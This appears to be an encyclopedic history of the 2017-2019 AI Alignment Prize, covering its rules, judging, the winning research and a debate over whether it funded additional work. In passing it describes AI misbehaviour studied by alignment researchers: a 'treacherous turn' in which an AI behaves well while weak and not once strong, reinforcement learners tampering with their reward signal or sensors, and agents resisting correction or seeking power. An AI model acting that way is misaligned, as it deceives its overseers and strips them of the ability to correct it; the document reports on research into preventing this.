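# The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019

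## How the prize was set up, funded and judged

The AI Alignment Prize was a cash contest for research on AI alignment. It ran for four rounds between November 2017 and January 2019, and anyone could enter by posting work publicly and sending in a link. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it, and Paul Christiano paid for the $60,000 in prizes.

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems, especially ones more capable than people, pursue goals that fit human goals. Much of the difficulty arises because designers write down a score, or train a system towards one, and the system looks for whatever actions score highest. Those may include actions that nobody wanted or thought to rule out. Designers can notice this and fix the score when the system is weak, but they may not get the chance when it is cleverer than they are. Cotra argues in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern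 deep learning* that dangerous goals could be difficult to avoid even if nobody sets out to program a harmful AI, especially if developers build advanced AI by deep learning, which means training large neural networks instead of writing out rules.

In *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) called AI alignment difficult, important and under-studied, and said they wanted more and better work on it. They posted the announcement on 3 November 2017 on LessWrong, a discussion site for long essays on reasoning, philosophy and AI. Activity on the site had fallen to a fraction of its peak by 2015, and a small team was now reviving it on new software. Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace worked on this full-time and Matthew Graves part-time, according to *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*. The new version opened to the public on 20 September 2017, about six weeks before the prize was announced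 (*LW 2.0 Open Beta starts 9/20*), and the site's team helped publicise the prize.

Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI and blogged about it, mainly about iterated amplification, a scheme in which a person, helped by copies of an AI system, trains a somewhat stronger system, then repeats the process with the new system. Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, wrote a blog and cross-posted to LessWrong. Slepnev had posted regularly on LessWrong for years as cousin_it, often about decision theory.

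The three organisers had no institutional backing. In spring 2018, a reader asked about donating in a tax-advantaged way through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that employed several of the entrants. An organiser answered that the prize had no link to MIRI or anyone else: "it's just us".

Christiano evidently gave his own reasons in a comment under the second round's results, where the commenter wrote of the prize money as his to keep or give away. He said he wanted a world in which good alignment work has steady funding and the people who do it have plenty of money. This aim is broader than buying particular pieces of research, and it put him on one side of a later dispute over paying for work already under way.

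### The rules at launch

Entries had to contain novel ideas about AI alignment and be first published online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. They could be any length, and the organisers said that important ideas can be short. Entrants had to submit their own work by 9pm Pacific Time on 31 December, either as a link in the comments or by email.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev promised a total of $5,000 to between one and five winners. First place would get at least $2,500, second place at least $1,000 and any other winner at least $500. With five winners, these minimums would use up the full $5,000, so the organisers could adjust the split only if they chose fewer. They would judge subjectively, with Christiano having the final say, and would pay the winners by 15 January 2018.

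Entries could be technical or philosophical work on AI alignment, or strategic research on related social, economic or political questions. The organisers excluded general AI research, such as work on better learning algorithms. They also excluded work on the dangers of existing machine learning systems, such as bias, unless it treated them in the context of future AI smarter than people. They thought these dangers were understudied too.

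Readers tested the edges of this in the comments, and the answers became part of the rules:

- People who worked on alignment for a living could enter. One asked whether it would be better to hold back and encourage newcomers, and the organisers replied that they certainly did not want to exclude experts.
- Teams could enter.
- Each person could win only once, though with as many ideas as they liked, preferably sent as one package. In practice the limit applied within a round, and several people won again in later ones.
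- A paper arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought could qualify, even if its reasons were no help in solving the problem.
- An expansion of an older post could qualify. The organisers preferred something self-contained, because an entry that leaned on many links to the author's earlier writing would be hard to judge.
- An entrant who wanted to go on improving a post after the deadline had to leave a frozen copy for the judges.

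One commenter pointed out that because entries were public, late entrants could learn from earlier ones. This gave contestants a reason to wait, although the field would have gained more from seeing their ideas immediately. The commenter proposed that Christiano promise credit to the earlier author whenever a later entry built on their work. The organisers do not seem to have dealt with the problem, but they did offer early entrants feedback, which also encouraged early posting, though perhaps less than credit would have.

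### Feedback and the black-box objection

The organisers said at the start that they might comment on early entries so that authors could improve them. They sent much of this feedback by private email. Some of it was editorial, such as telling one early entrant that the easiest improvement would be to add a simple real-world example to each section. People who had entered too close to the deadline, or who had lost, could ask for comments afterwards, and several did. One round-one entrant wrote that a comment which engages with the work and brings a different perspective can be almost more rewarding than money.

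Slepnev kept sending nearly the same message, and he published it three days after the first results as *Beware of black boxes in AI alignment research* (Slepnev, 2018). He compared the field to building a bridge across a river. The near bank has materials that people understand, such as mathematics, physics and computer science. Things like desire, empathy and respect are on the far bank, and they would be very useful for the bridge, but nobody knows how they work inside. An entrant who proposes giving the AI empathy is using material from the far bank before anyone can reach it.

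Slepnev then considered the obvious workaround, training a neural network to imitate human values without understanding them. He thought it unsafe to bet the future on an imitation, even one that passes many tests, and he pointed to three ideas. Adversarial examples are inputs, often only slightly altered, that cause a trained network to make serious errors. A treacherous turn happens when an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong. A nonsentient upload would be a copy of a person that acts like the original but has no experiences. In each case the behaviour looks right for a while, or from outside, but the reasons behind it are wrong. Slepnev credited the point to an older essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong.

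An entrant who had sketched a software design at some length defended designing from the top down. Architects who work this way start with a vague idea of the whole and break it into slightly less vague parts, so the entrant did not consider the lack of a full specification for a part a strong objection early on. Better objections would be that the finished system would not do what people need, that nobody could make some part secure, or that some part looks as hard to build as the entire project. The entrant thought that reducing an impossibly difficult problem to extremely difficult parts would be progress, and that contests suited top-down work especially well because academic journals already publish bottom-up work.

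In a blunt reply, the writer, evidently Slepnev, said that software development was a poor model for alignment and that fundamental science, where people come to understand things step by step, was a better one. He recalled the programmer Ron Jeffries, who tried to write a sudoku solver by a fashionable development method without knowing the standard search technique, struggled for a few weeks and stopped. He said the entrant's post had made several real steps at the start, but the many pages of design after them had not advanced his understanding of alignment in any way, and "That's the criterion I use." He added that perhaps contestants should be told to advance the field a little, not to solve alignment in one go.

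This is the closest the organisers came to publishing a judging standard, and it is demanding for amateurs, who are the most likely to submit a complete solution. Another commenter read the objection more narrowly, as a warning from Slepnev against components whose behaviour nobody can reason about. On that reading, a learned component was acceptable if its designer had good arguments for why it would behave as expected. The judges could also reward an entry whose design they doubted. In the first round they gave $2,000 to John Maxwell for a proposal they said they were not fans of, because they found the philosophical ideas that came with it intriguing (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018). In later rounds the organisers twice mentioned how much good discussion a winner's posts had led to, so an entry's effect on readers seems to have counted as well as its content.

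### Publicity for winners, and for blog posts

After the first round, a reader asked for links to all the entries. An organiser declined, conceding that this was "a bit contentious", and wrote that a large part of the prize's value came from "restricting our signal boost to only winners". The idea is that readers have limited attention, so a list of six links guides them better than a list of forty. Someone objected that the organisers could link to every entry and clearly label the winners, but the reader who had asked for the links came to agree with the organisers. In the third round, one entrant applied the same logic to his own posts and asked that, if he won, the judges name only the ones they most wanted people to see.

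Because of the refusal, nobody can now compare the winners with all the entries they beat. Most entries were public, in the comment threads or on their authors' blogs, but those sent by email are hard to trace.

In March 2018, in a reminder about the second deadline, Mowshowitz wrote that one of the organisers' key goals was to raise the prestige of work that people publish on their own platforms, so that authors and readers would take it seriously. He said that many of the best ideas come from such work, even though people tend to assume that science advances through official papers in official journals and that blog posts are for fun or for thinking aloud. Under the first results, one reader said it had not occurred to them that a blog post could be a legitimate entry, and that they might otherwise have submitted something. Another thought that the extra standing of papers may be partly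 earned, at least where a selective journal has put them through peer review. The judges favoured neither form, giving first prize to a blog post in round one and to a long academic paper in round two.

### The four rounds

The organisers treated the announced sum as a floor, and in three rounds out of four they paid more.

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Announced minimum | Paid | Awards |
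|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | over 40 | $5,000 | $15,000 | 6 |
| 2 | 15 January to 31 March 2018 | 37 | $10,000 | $15,000 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | 12 (participants) | $10,000 | $10,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | $10,000 | $20,000 | 4 |
| Total | | | $35,000 | $60,000 | 17 |

The four sums above add up to $60,000. LessWrong's summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, lists the same sums but gives their total as $50,000, which is an addition error.

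The figures in the entries column may not all count the same thing. For the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported entries from 12 participants, who may have submitted more than 12 separate works. The difference is probably small. In round two the organisers accepted four posts by Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, as a single entry, so their earlier totals may also have been close to a count of people. Even if they were not, the drop from 37 to 12 is too large for the change of unit to explain.

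The rules changed little. The organisers chose six winners in round one, despite their limit of five. For round two, they raised the minimum prizes to $5,000 for first place, $2,000 for second and $1,000 for any other winner.

When Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) announced the second round's results and opened the third, they also widened the publication window. Authors could now enter anything they had posted since 1 January 2018 and had not already submitted, including posts that had missed the second deadline or that they had written without the prize in mind.

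The organisers kept round four open for five and a half months because they suspected that two and a half had been too short. They asked each participant for only one entry, possibly in several parts, instead of a list of entries on different topics. They also promised to try to comment on every early entry, having previously said only that they might. The eligibility window was narrower than before. Work had to date from 15 July or later, so anything posted in the first two weeks of July fell outside both this round and the previous one. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) paid out twice the promised minimum and closed the contest in their *Announcement* of the fourth round's winners.

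## What won, and what became of it

Most of the winning work was theory, and much of it concerned idealised agents that nobody could build in 2018. The judges made these 17 awards:

| Round | Winner | Work | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scott Garrabrant | *Goodhart Taxonomy* | $5,000 |
| 1 | Tobias Baumann | *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* | $2,000 |
| 1 | Vanessa Kosoy | Three posts on delegative reinforcement learning | $2,000 |
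| 1 | John Maxwell | *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration* | $2,000 |
| 1 | Alex Mennen | Posts on legibility to other agents and on learning the goals of simple agents | $2,000 |
| 1 | Caspar Oesterheld | A post and a paper on which decision theories different environments produce | $2,000 |
| 2 | Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter | *The Alignment Problem for History-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learners* | $5,000 |
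| 2 | Scott Garrabrant | Four LessWrong posts | $4,000 |
| 2 | Stuart Armstrong | *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*, and other posts | $3,000 |
| 2 | Vanessa Kosoy | *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* | $2,000 |
| 2 | Alex Zhu | LessWrong posts framing several alignment problems | $1,000 |
| 3 | Vanessa Kosoy | *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* | $7,500 |
| 3 | Alexander Turner | *Worrying About the Vase: Whitelisting* and *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* | $2,500 |
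| 4 | Alexander Turner | *Penalizing Impact via Attainable Utility Preservation* | $7,500 |
| 4 | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | The *Embedded Agency* sequence | $7,500 |
| 4 | Ryan Carey | *Addressing three problems with counterfactual corrigibility* | $2,500 |
| 4 | Wei Dai | *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* | $2,500 |

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

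People often cannot measure what they want, so they aim at something they can measure. Goodhart's law, which takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, is that such a proxy tends to stop working once people aim at it. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant split the law into four mechanisms and illustrated them with basketball:

- Regressional: the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so picking the highest score also picks out errors. Height helps in basketball, but a team that chose players by height alone would miss better, shorter ones.
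- Extremal: hard selection leads to cases outside the range where the correlation held. The tallest man on record, at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Playing basketball will not make anyone taller.
- Adversarial: other people learn what the proxy is and game it. Players can lie about their height.

The regressional case has simple mathematics. Suppose that an option's score is its true value plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2, half of which comes from the true value, so the best estimate of the true value is half the score:

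expected true value = score × 1 / (1 + 1)

An option that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2, so anyone who expected 4 will on average be disappointed. It is still a better choice than an option that scores 3 on the same test. But an option that scores 3 on a more careful test, with an error variance of 0.25, has an expected true value of 3 / 1.25 = 2.4, so it is a better choice than the option that scored 4.

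Whoever is choosing can make this correction if they know how large the errors are. In the paper version of *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant therefore considered regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat. They found extremal Goodhart scarier, because a system can behave well throughout the range people have seen and then change sharply, with little or no warning.

Mowshowitz and colleagues gave the post first prize for breaking down a widely known law in a new and valuable way. David Manheim then worked with Garrabrant on a formal paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), which expresses the four mechanisms mathematically and subdivides the causal and adversarial ones. Manheim wrote under the first results that he had wanted to clear up a confusion about those two. He and Garrabrant left out the discussion of AI, partly because they found it hard to agree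 on and partly because Manheim wanted the paper to be useful outside AI. He entered the paper in round two, but it did not win a prize.

Other researchers soon took up the four categories. Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky summarised them in *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), then discussed case studies of harm caused by metrics in online platforms and businesses.

Later work has concentrated on when a proxy will fail badly, which a taxonomy does not show. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that this depends critically on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. In the example above, errors are normally distributed and a higher score always means a higher expected value. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, an enormous score nearly always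 comes from an enormous error, and the expected true value falls back towards the average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak where further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong where it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence, which real proxies may well break.

Nobody has settled how severe the damage could be. Vojtěch Kovařík and colleagues reviewed this literature in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), including Manheim and Garrabrant's paper, and found that none of it directly addressed which models would be informative about failures on the scale of human extinction.

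### Where reinforcement learners go wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to choose those that bring more reward. Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper catalogues ways in which such an agent can come to pursue something its designers did not want, and suggests a remedy for each. The designers may have written the wrong reward function. The agent may interfere with the reward signal, or feed its own sensors false input that brings reward. It may also meet situations unlike any in its training. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised the paper for its detail and rigour, and for tying together a lot of earlier work.

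In the title, "history-based" means that the agent works from everything it has observed so far, because it does not assume that its current observation shows the whole state of the world. "Bayesian" means that it assigns probabilities to many possible environments and updates them as it observes more. This setup is far more general than most practical systems, and it lets the theory cover agents that model their own sensors and hardware.

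One reader posted section-by-section notes under the results, and two of the objections are fairly fundamental. In one, the reader questioned the paper's practice of comparing the human's and the agent's utility for the same policy. If a person values two policies at 1 and 2 and the agent values them at 10 and 20, they want the same thing, but their utilities differ. The reader thought it better to ask how much true utility people lose when the agent chooses the policy.

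The other objection concerned "decoupled" data. An agent that learns how good a state is only by being in it can be misled, because a state that corrupts the reward signal will look excellent. Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to let the agent learn about a state without being in it, for instance from a person's description. The reader agreed that this helps, but pointed out that the agent must still guess about situations nobody has described and can guess wrong. Everitt thanked the reader and promised to update the draft.

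Everitt and Hutter later wrote *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with Ramana Kumar and Victoria Krakovna. They used causal diagrams to show what an agent observes, chooses and gets rewarded for, so that a designer can check whether a setup gives the agent a reason to tamper.

### Why Kosoy wanted regret bounds

Kosoy won in each of the first three rounds, for parts of one research programme. Her aim is a mathematical theory of agents good enough that designers could prove an AI system aligned under stated assumptions. The main tool is the regret bound, a proved limit on how much worse a learning agent does than the best policy it could have followed:

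regret = expected reward of the best policy for the true environment − expected reward of the agent

An agent that starts out ignorant cannot do the best thing in every possible environment. A theorist can instead require that, in the long run, the agent lose only a small fraction of the possible reward to ignorance, whichever of a large class of environments it is in. If an agent can get at most 1 point per round and needs 100 rounds to learn which lever gives the most points, it loses at most 100 points. That is a tenth of what it could get in 1,000 rounds and a thousandth of what it could get in 100,000.

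This breaks down if one of the levers does irreversible damage, because the agent cannot safely find out which one by trying them. Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, which won in round one, addresses such traps by letting the agent hand a decision to an adviser, such as a person, and learn from what the adviser does. The theory assumes that the adviser avoids the traps. The judges thought it obviously important to prove performance bounds for agents that learn goals from each other.

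Her round-two winner is about quantilizers, which limit optimisation by picking at random from, say, the top 1% of the actions that a trusted source would take, instead of taking the highest-scoring action. No action is then more than 100 times as likely as under the trusted source, which limits the damage from a bad proxy. Kosoy worked this out for agents that make a sequence of decisions, and MIRI listed a follow-up, *Computing An Exact Quantilal Policy*, in the newsletter that reported the round-two results.

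The agenda essay, which won first prize in round three, explains how these pieces fit together. Mowshowitz and Slepnev found it much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. They said that "most importantly" it explained why she was working on these problems, concretely enough for people to disagree productively.

Kosoy has continued her research. In *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, she dropped the usual assumption that the agent sees its reward every round. She derived a regret bound for an agent that can only estimate its reward by running an experiment, and may have to give up some reward to do so. This is closer to the alignment problem, because an agent can't read what people value off a sensor. From 2020 she and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for agents that are too small to hold an exact model of the world and so plan for the worst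 case across a set of models.

The non-profit ALTER later offered a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Judges would give each of three finalists a score out of 16, and ALTER would pay only if someone reached 12. Kosoy wrote that the main reason for organising the prize was to hire people to continue the work, and that a contest was a good way to find researchers who need little guidance. Five years after the essay, the programme had money but was short of people. Its idealised agents still differ greatly from the neural networks that companies train.

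### From whitelists to attainable utility

A robot told to cross a room may knock over a vase because its reward function does not cover vases. An impact measure is a penalty that discourages an agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Turner's first attempt was whitelisting, in which the agent has a list of acceptable kinds of change and is penalized for any other. Turner said under the *Announcement* that the core idea came within an hour of thinking about *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote.

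Demski commented that whitelisting's most damning failure seemed to be clinginess. An agent that is penalized for every unlisted change, whoever causes it, has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Turner had expected to spend a whole summer overcoming this, but found an answer after about five hours' work on a flight. That answer became the second of the two posts that won in round three.

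Attainable utility preservation, which shared first prize in round four, does away with the list. The designer gives the agent some side goals and measures how well it could pursue each of them after an action, compared with doing nothing. Turner has scaled the penalty in different ways, but a simple version is:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ is how much of side goal i the agent could achieve afterward, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

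Suppose two side goals would be worth 10 and 6 after inaction, but 4 and 7 after an action. The changes are 6 and 1, which average 3.5. If the action earns a task reward of 3 and inaction earns nothing, the action's adjusted reward is −0.5 at λ = 1, so the agent does not act, and 1.25 at λ = 0.5, so it does.

The penalty counts the second goal even though it became easier. This is deliberate, because an agent that seizes money or computers can pursue nearly any goal better, and the formula penalizes that too. The comparison with inaction also helps with clinginess. If somebody else is about to break the vase, it will break when the agent does nothing, so the agent receives no penalty for letting it happen.

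When an AI system does nothing, its programmers get confused and try to fix it, so an agent that uses inaction as its baseline for comparison may treat this unusual situation as normal. The reader of Everitt and Hutter's paper had already noticed the same weakness in their use of a default policy.

The judges published no reasons for their decisions in round four. The Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Turner had been an intern, published a notice of the award (CHAI, 2019). Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli then tested the method in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), using a game in which patterns spread and die by simple rules. One randomly generated side goal was enough to reduce side effects while the agent still did its tasks. This is encouraging, but agents in games are too weak to search hard for a way around the penalty, and a much more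 capable agent might find one.

The idea about power has probably spread further than the penalty. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues proved that in many environments, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions. This gave a mathematical form to an old worry about capable AI.

### Agents inside the world they act on

*Embedded Agency*, by Demski and Garrabrant, shared first prize in round four. Standard theories treat an agent like someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but thinks outside the game. A real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, so it can be damaged, copied or altered like anything else. Demski and Garrabrant sorted the resulting difficulties into four areas.

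Decision theory is about how to choose, which is harder for an agent that can reason about its own program. Suppose it can take either $5 or $10. If it somehow proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing, it takes the $5. What it proved is then vacuously true, because it never takes the $10, but it has still chosen the smaller sum. Embedded world-models is the problem of modelling a world that is bigger than the agent and contains it. Robust delegation is the problem of building or becoming a successor that is more intelligent but keeps the original aims. Goodhart's law applies here because the successor will optimise whatever proxy it is given. Subsystem alignment is the problem of stopping parts of an agent from pursuing their own goals.

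This work mostly describes confusions and offers few solutions. Its later influence has been uneven. Subsystem alignment soon reached a wide audience through *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Evan Hubinger and others. They asked what happens when training produces a network that itself pursues a goal, and whether that goal will match the one used in training. Researchers now call this matching problem inner alignment, and it is a standard topic in the field.

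Garrabrant's own work became more abstract. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, Filan (2021) interviewed him about a way to describe how things depend on one another without assuming from the start that beliefs or agents exist. They discussed what it might contribute to embedded agency. MIRI, which had employed Demski and Garrabrant, moved towards policy and public communication and parted with its agent foundations team in 2024.

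### The other awards

Garrabrant listed his four round-two posts from most to fewest reader votes and said his own ranking was the reverse. The judges called each a small but noticeable step forward. Readers seem to have better predicted which post would last, since the one they ranked highest, *Robustness to Scale*, is the one people still use. In it, Garrabrant asks whether a design would still be safe if the AI became much more capable, if it were less capable than planned, or if one part outgrew another. One commenter later called the question a "go-to" test for alignment proposals. Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022) is devoted to the less capable case, which its writer had been slow to value.

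Next came *Sources of intuitions and data on AGI*, on what people can learn about future AI from current machine learning, humans, groups and abstract models, and where each misleads. In *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, Garrabrant warns against asking when advanced AI will arrive "conditioned on" no other disaster coming first. If AI and nuclear war are independent and each is equally likely to come at any time in the next 100 years, the median for AI is 50 years. Conditioning on AI coming first makes early dates more likely. Garrabrant gives the new median as 33 years, but that is the mean, and the median is about 29. Garrabrant's favourite was *Knowledge is Freedom*, which defines knowing a fact as being able to make one's actions depend on it. An agent therefore cannot know its own action, because it cannot follow the policy of taking an action exactly when it does not take it.

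Several winners wrote about what people want and how an AI might get it wrong. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the many ways human values are under-defined. He also entered a proof that behaviour alone cannot reveal a person's values, because someone who wants something and pursues it perfectly acts just like someone who wants the opposite and gets everything backwards.

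In *Reframing misaligned AGI's*, Zhu compared an AI trained on human approval to a powerful, well-meaning assistant who learned about people from Wikipedia. A commenter replied that a smarter assistant would fix this, whereas an AI with a bad goal would not care. Zhu agreed about bad goals but said the comparison applied only to AIs that are trying to serve people and are not yet good enough at it.

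Dai started from the possibility that human values are fragile, and that a well-meaning AI could corrupt them by accident or a hostile one on purpose. Maxwell hoped that a system that builds its own concepts from data could learn to represent what people mean by "good". Carey worked on corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, and tried to fix three faults in one method for achieving it.

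The remaining round-one winners wrote about how agents deal with incentives and with one another. Baumann proposed giving an AI an extra goal that its makers do not care about, so that anyone trying to extort it would threaten that goal instead of something people value. Mennen suggested that an agent could make itself more predictable to others by committing to a weaker form of reasoning, and also wrote about inferring the goals of a simple agent, such as a game player. Oesterheld studied which decision rules an agent would learn from reinforcement learning or from futarchy, which uses betting markets to make decisions, and the judges liked this new approach.

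## Whether the prize produced research that would not otherwise exist

Additional work is research that nobody would have done, finished or published without the prize. It is hard to identify because nobody can observe what entrants would have done without the contest. Publication dates help little because the rules required authors to publish within a set window, so a paper that took three years could have the same date as an essay that someone wrote for the money. The rules did not require entrants to say why they had written their entries, and when a commenter later suggested surveying applicants, no survey seems to have followed. Most of the evidence comes from comments people volunteered, and the winners who commented were replying to people who had just given them money.

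Even work that would not exist without the prize may add less to the field than it seems to. A full-time alignment researcher who writes an essay for a prize puts off other alignment work, so the field gains only the difference in value between the two. The field gains the essay's full value when a student gives up free evenings to write it.

### Drafts that the prize got finished

In a comment on the first results, a reader asked whether the winners would have written their pieces anyway. Garrabrant's answer is some of the best evidence in the prize's favour. *Goodhart Taxonomy* had been in his drafts folder for months, 20 percent written, and he said he would probably not have finished it without the prize. He also said that finishing it had "jump started me writing publicly" and led to his later posts. Those probably include the four he entered in round two, one of which was *Robustness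 to Scale*. If so, the first award deserves some credit for them.

Garrabrant wrote an earlier version of the post, *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, which had three mechanisms instead of four and which he later marked as deprecated in favour of the update. "Goodhart's curse" is Yudkowsky's name for the way that optimising a proxy selects cases where the proxy overstates the goal. So the prize probably gave readers a finished explanation of an idea that Garrabrant already had.

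Kosoy said something similar when the contest closed. She thought she would probably not have written her agenda essay without the prize, or would have written it much later, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but an essay seemed suitable for this contest. She also said that writing it had been the right use of her time regardless of the prize. The judges had singled out the essay's account of her reasons, which a paper full of theorems can easily leave out.

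Mowshowitz and Slepnev listed both Garrabrant and Kosoy under MIRI, and both would presumably have continued their research without the prize. By their own accounts, the prize mainly changed how much of it they wrote up for other people. That still matters, because other researchers can't build on work that isn't shared.

Some people who never won also said the prize had motivated them. One reader commented under the results post from Mowshowitz and colleagues that the prize had spurred them to put some effort into alignment, for reasons they did not fully understand. They were confident that money was not a reason, and they expected any worthwhile post to get feedback even without the prize. They guessed that they had taken the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted input from amateurs. The launch announcement had not affected them, but the list of winners did, possibly because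 they had once argued with one of the winners and thought of that person as an equal.

The deadlines had mixed effects. One entrant greatly expanded a two-page article on self-deception in the couple of months before the second deadline. Manheim hoped to finish a paper on adversarial Goodhart by the same date but missed it. Another reader, whom an organiser had encouraged to enter, promised to "err on the side of rushing a little", but then found the philosophy they were reading unproductive and had nothing to submit. Someone else wrote under the final results that they had considered writing more to compete for the money but did no extra work.

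### Work that already had other reasons behind it

Turner described whitelisting as "my secret research". He spent perhaps five to ten hours a week on it for a few months, plus time spent thinking on walks, in the shower and in boring classes. He developed it for his application to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, then extended it as his final project in a Bayesian statistics course. Demski's comment prompted the second post. After Turner found the answer, he spent another three hours formalising it a bit and five making it look nice.

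So the prize contributed little to the work, except perhaps some of the polishing. His application evidently succeeded, and the internship at CHAI may well have helped his later work more than the $2,500 he won in round three.

Mennen's idea about learning the goals of a game-playing agent also came before the prize. He remembered having it at AI Summer Fellows 2017 and developing it a bit later, although the contest may have given him a reason to post it. In round two, an entrant asked whether he could submit a paper on military AI that he had written with David Denkenberger. The paper had been online as a preprint since December and was due to appear in an academic book. By round three, the organisers explicitly accepted posts written without the prize in mind.

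When the contest closed, a commenter who worked on LessWrong observed that all the winners seemed either to work on alignment full-time or to have enough financial support to give it their full attention. The commenter counted 16 awards, but there were 17. The commenter had not entered because they expected a winning piece to take about a month, and they suggested smaller prizes for good efforts that did not succeed.

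Turner replied that during round three he had been researching computational molecule design and finishing coursework. He had no research funding during the school year, so he worked part of the time as a teaching assistant. The commenter's claim was therefore too strong. But Turner's case does little to show that the prize produced new research, because he had other reasons for starting the work.

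Another commenter, who had stopped thinking about the prize until the final results appeared, said that after the first round it had become a reward for the best alignment work of the previous few months. They had wanted it to pay for research that would not otherwise happen, but wondered whether anyone else saw that as its purpose. The organisers at least partly did, since they asked for both more and better work in their launch announcement.

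### Who received the money

Fourteen different people won, but three of them took more than half of the $60,000. Kosoy received $11,500 and Turner $10,000. Garrabrant received $9,000 by himself and shared a $7,500 prize with Demski. If the two split it equally, the totals were:

| Winner | Awards | Total | Share of all prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scott Garrabrant | 3 (one joint) | $12,750 | 21% |
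| Vanessa Kosoy | 3 | $11,500 | 19% |
| Alexander Turner | 2 | $10,000 | 17% |
| The other 11 people | 10 (one joint with Garrabrant) | $25,750 | 43% |

Even excluding the joint prize, the three received $30,500. Assuming the same equal split, people who had won in an earlier round received $24,750 of the $45,000 that Christiano paid after round one, or 55%.

The organisers gave winners' affiliations in the first two rounds and described three people as unaffiliated: Maxwell and Mennen in round one and Zhu in round two. Together these three received $5,000 of the $30,000. The rest went to people at MIRI, the Foundational Research Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Australian National University and DeepMind.

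Garrabrant and Kosoy, the two biggest winners, were established researchers, and they made the clearest claims that the prize had caused them to write something. Turner started with much less support, but his work probably depended on the prize least. *Goodhart Taxonomy* and the agenda essay, which Garrabrant and Kosoy credited to the prize, won $12,500 between them, about a fifth of the total. Most of the other winners never said publicly what they would have done without the prize, so the testimony does not show that most of the money had no effect.

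### The argument over the Everitt and Hutter award

Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper won first prize in round two, which was open for eleven weeks. A commenter on the results said that if the goal was to stimulate work that would not otherwise have happened, they did not see the point of rewarding a paper that was already in the works and happened to come out during the contest. Nobody in the thread argued that the prize had caused the paper.

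Christiano, who evidently wrote the reply, defended the award as part of his aim to fund good alignment work steadily. He argued that refusing to pay for work that would have happened anyway would "save" money only by leaving it with him instead of a researcher who was doing that work. He also thought such a rule would create bad incentives, even if the judges excluded only the obvious cases. Every winner would need to make it look as though the prize had plausibly made a difference, and it would become very hard to tell when it had. He already wished there were less social pressure of this kind.

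This is a strong argument against asking entrants to prove they would not have done the work without the prize. It also slightly weakens the testimony in the prize's favour, because people who feel that pressure may overstate what the prize did for them. Kosoy and Garrabrant gave specific reasons, which makes their accounts more believable than general thanks would be.

Another commenter said that a prize should reward output, whether or not it would have existed anyway, and compared this to training forecasters. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for instance, it rains on 70% of the days when they say there is a 70% chance of rain. But a forecaster in a place where it rains half the time can be perfectly calibrated by saying 50% every day, which is useless. The commenter advised optimising the log score, the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and treating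 poor calibration as a chance to improve that score.

Suppose the chance of rain is really 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and a second forecaster says 80% and 20%. This forecaster is miscalibrated, but scores better on average:

always saying 50%: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

saying 80% or 20%: 0.9 × ln 0.8 + 0.1 × ln 0.2 ≈ −0.36

Similarly, a contest that favored papers written because of the prize could end up paying for poor work. But the comparison with forecasting is imperfect because better calibration raises a forecaster's log score, while being prompted by a prize doesn't make a paper any better. Paying for output leads to additional work only if people expect the payment and change their plans.

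A third reply was that if the organisers wanted to make useful work on AI safety more prestigious, the prize could succeed without having motivated the winners, as long as enough people trusted the judges to choose mainly on usefulness. On this view, Everitt and Hutter were good winners because their paper was long, rigorous and obviously serious. Everitt wrote that the recognition was more important than the money.

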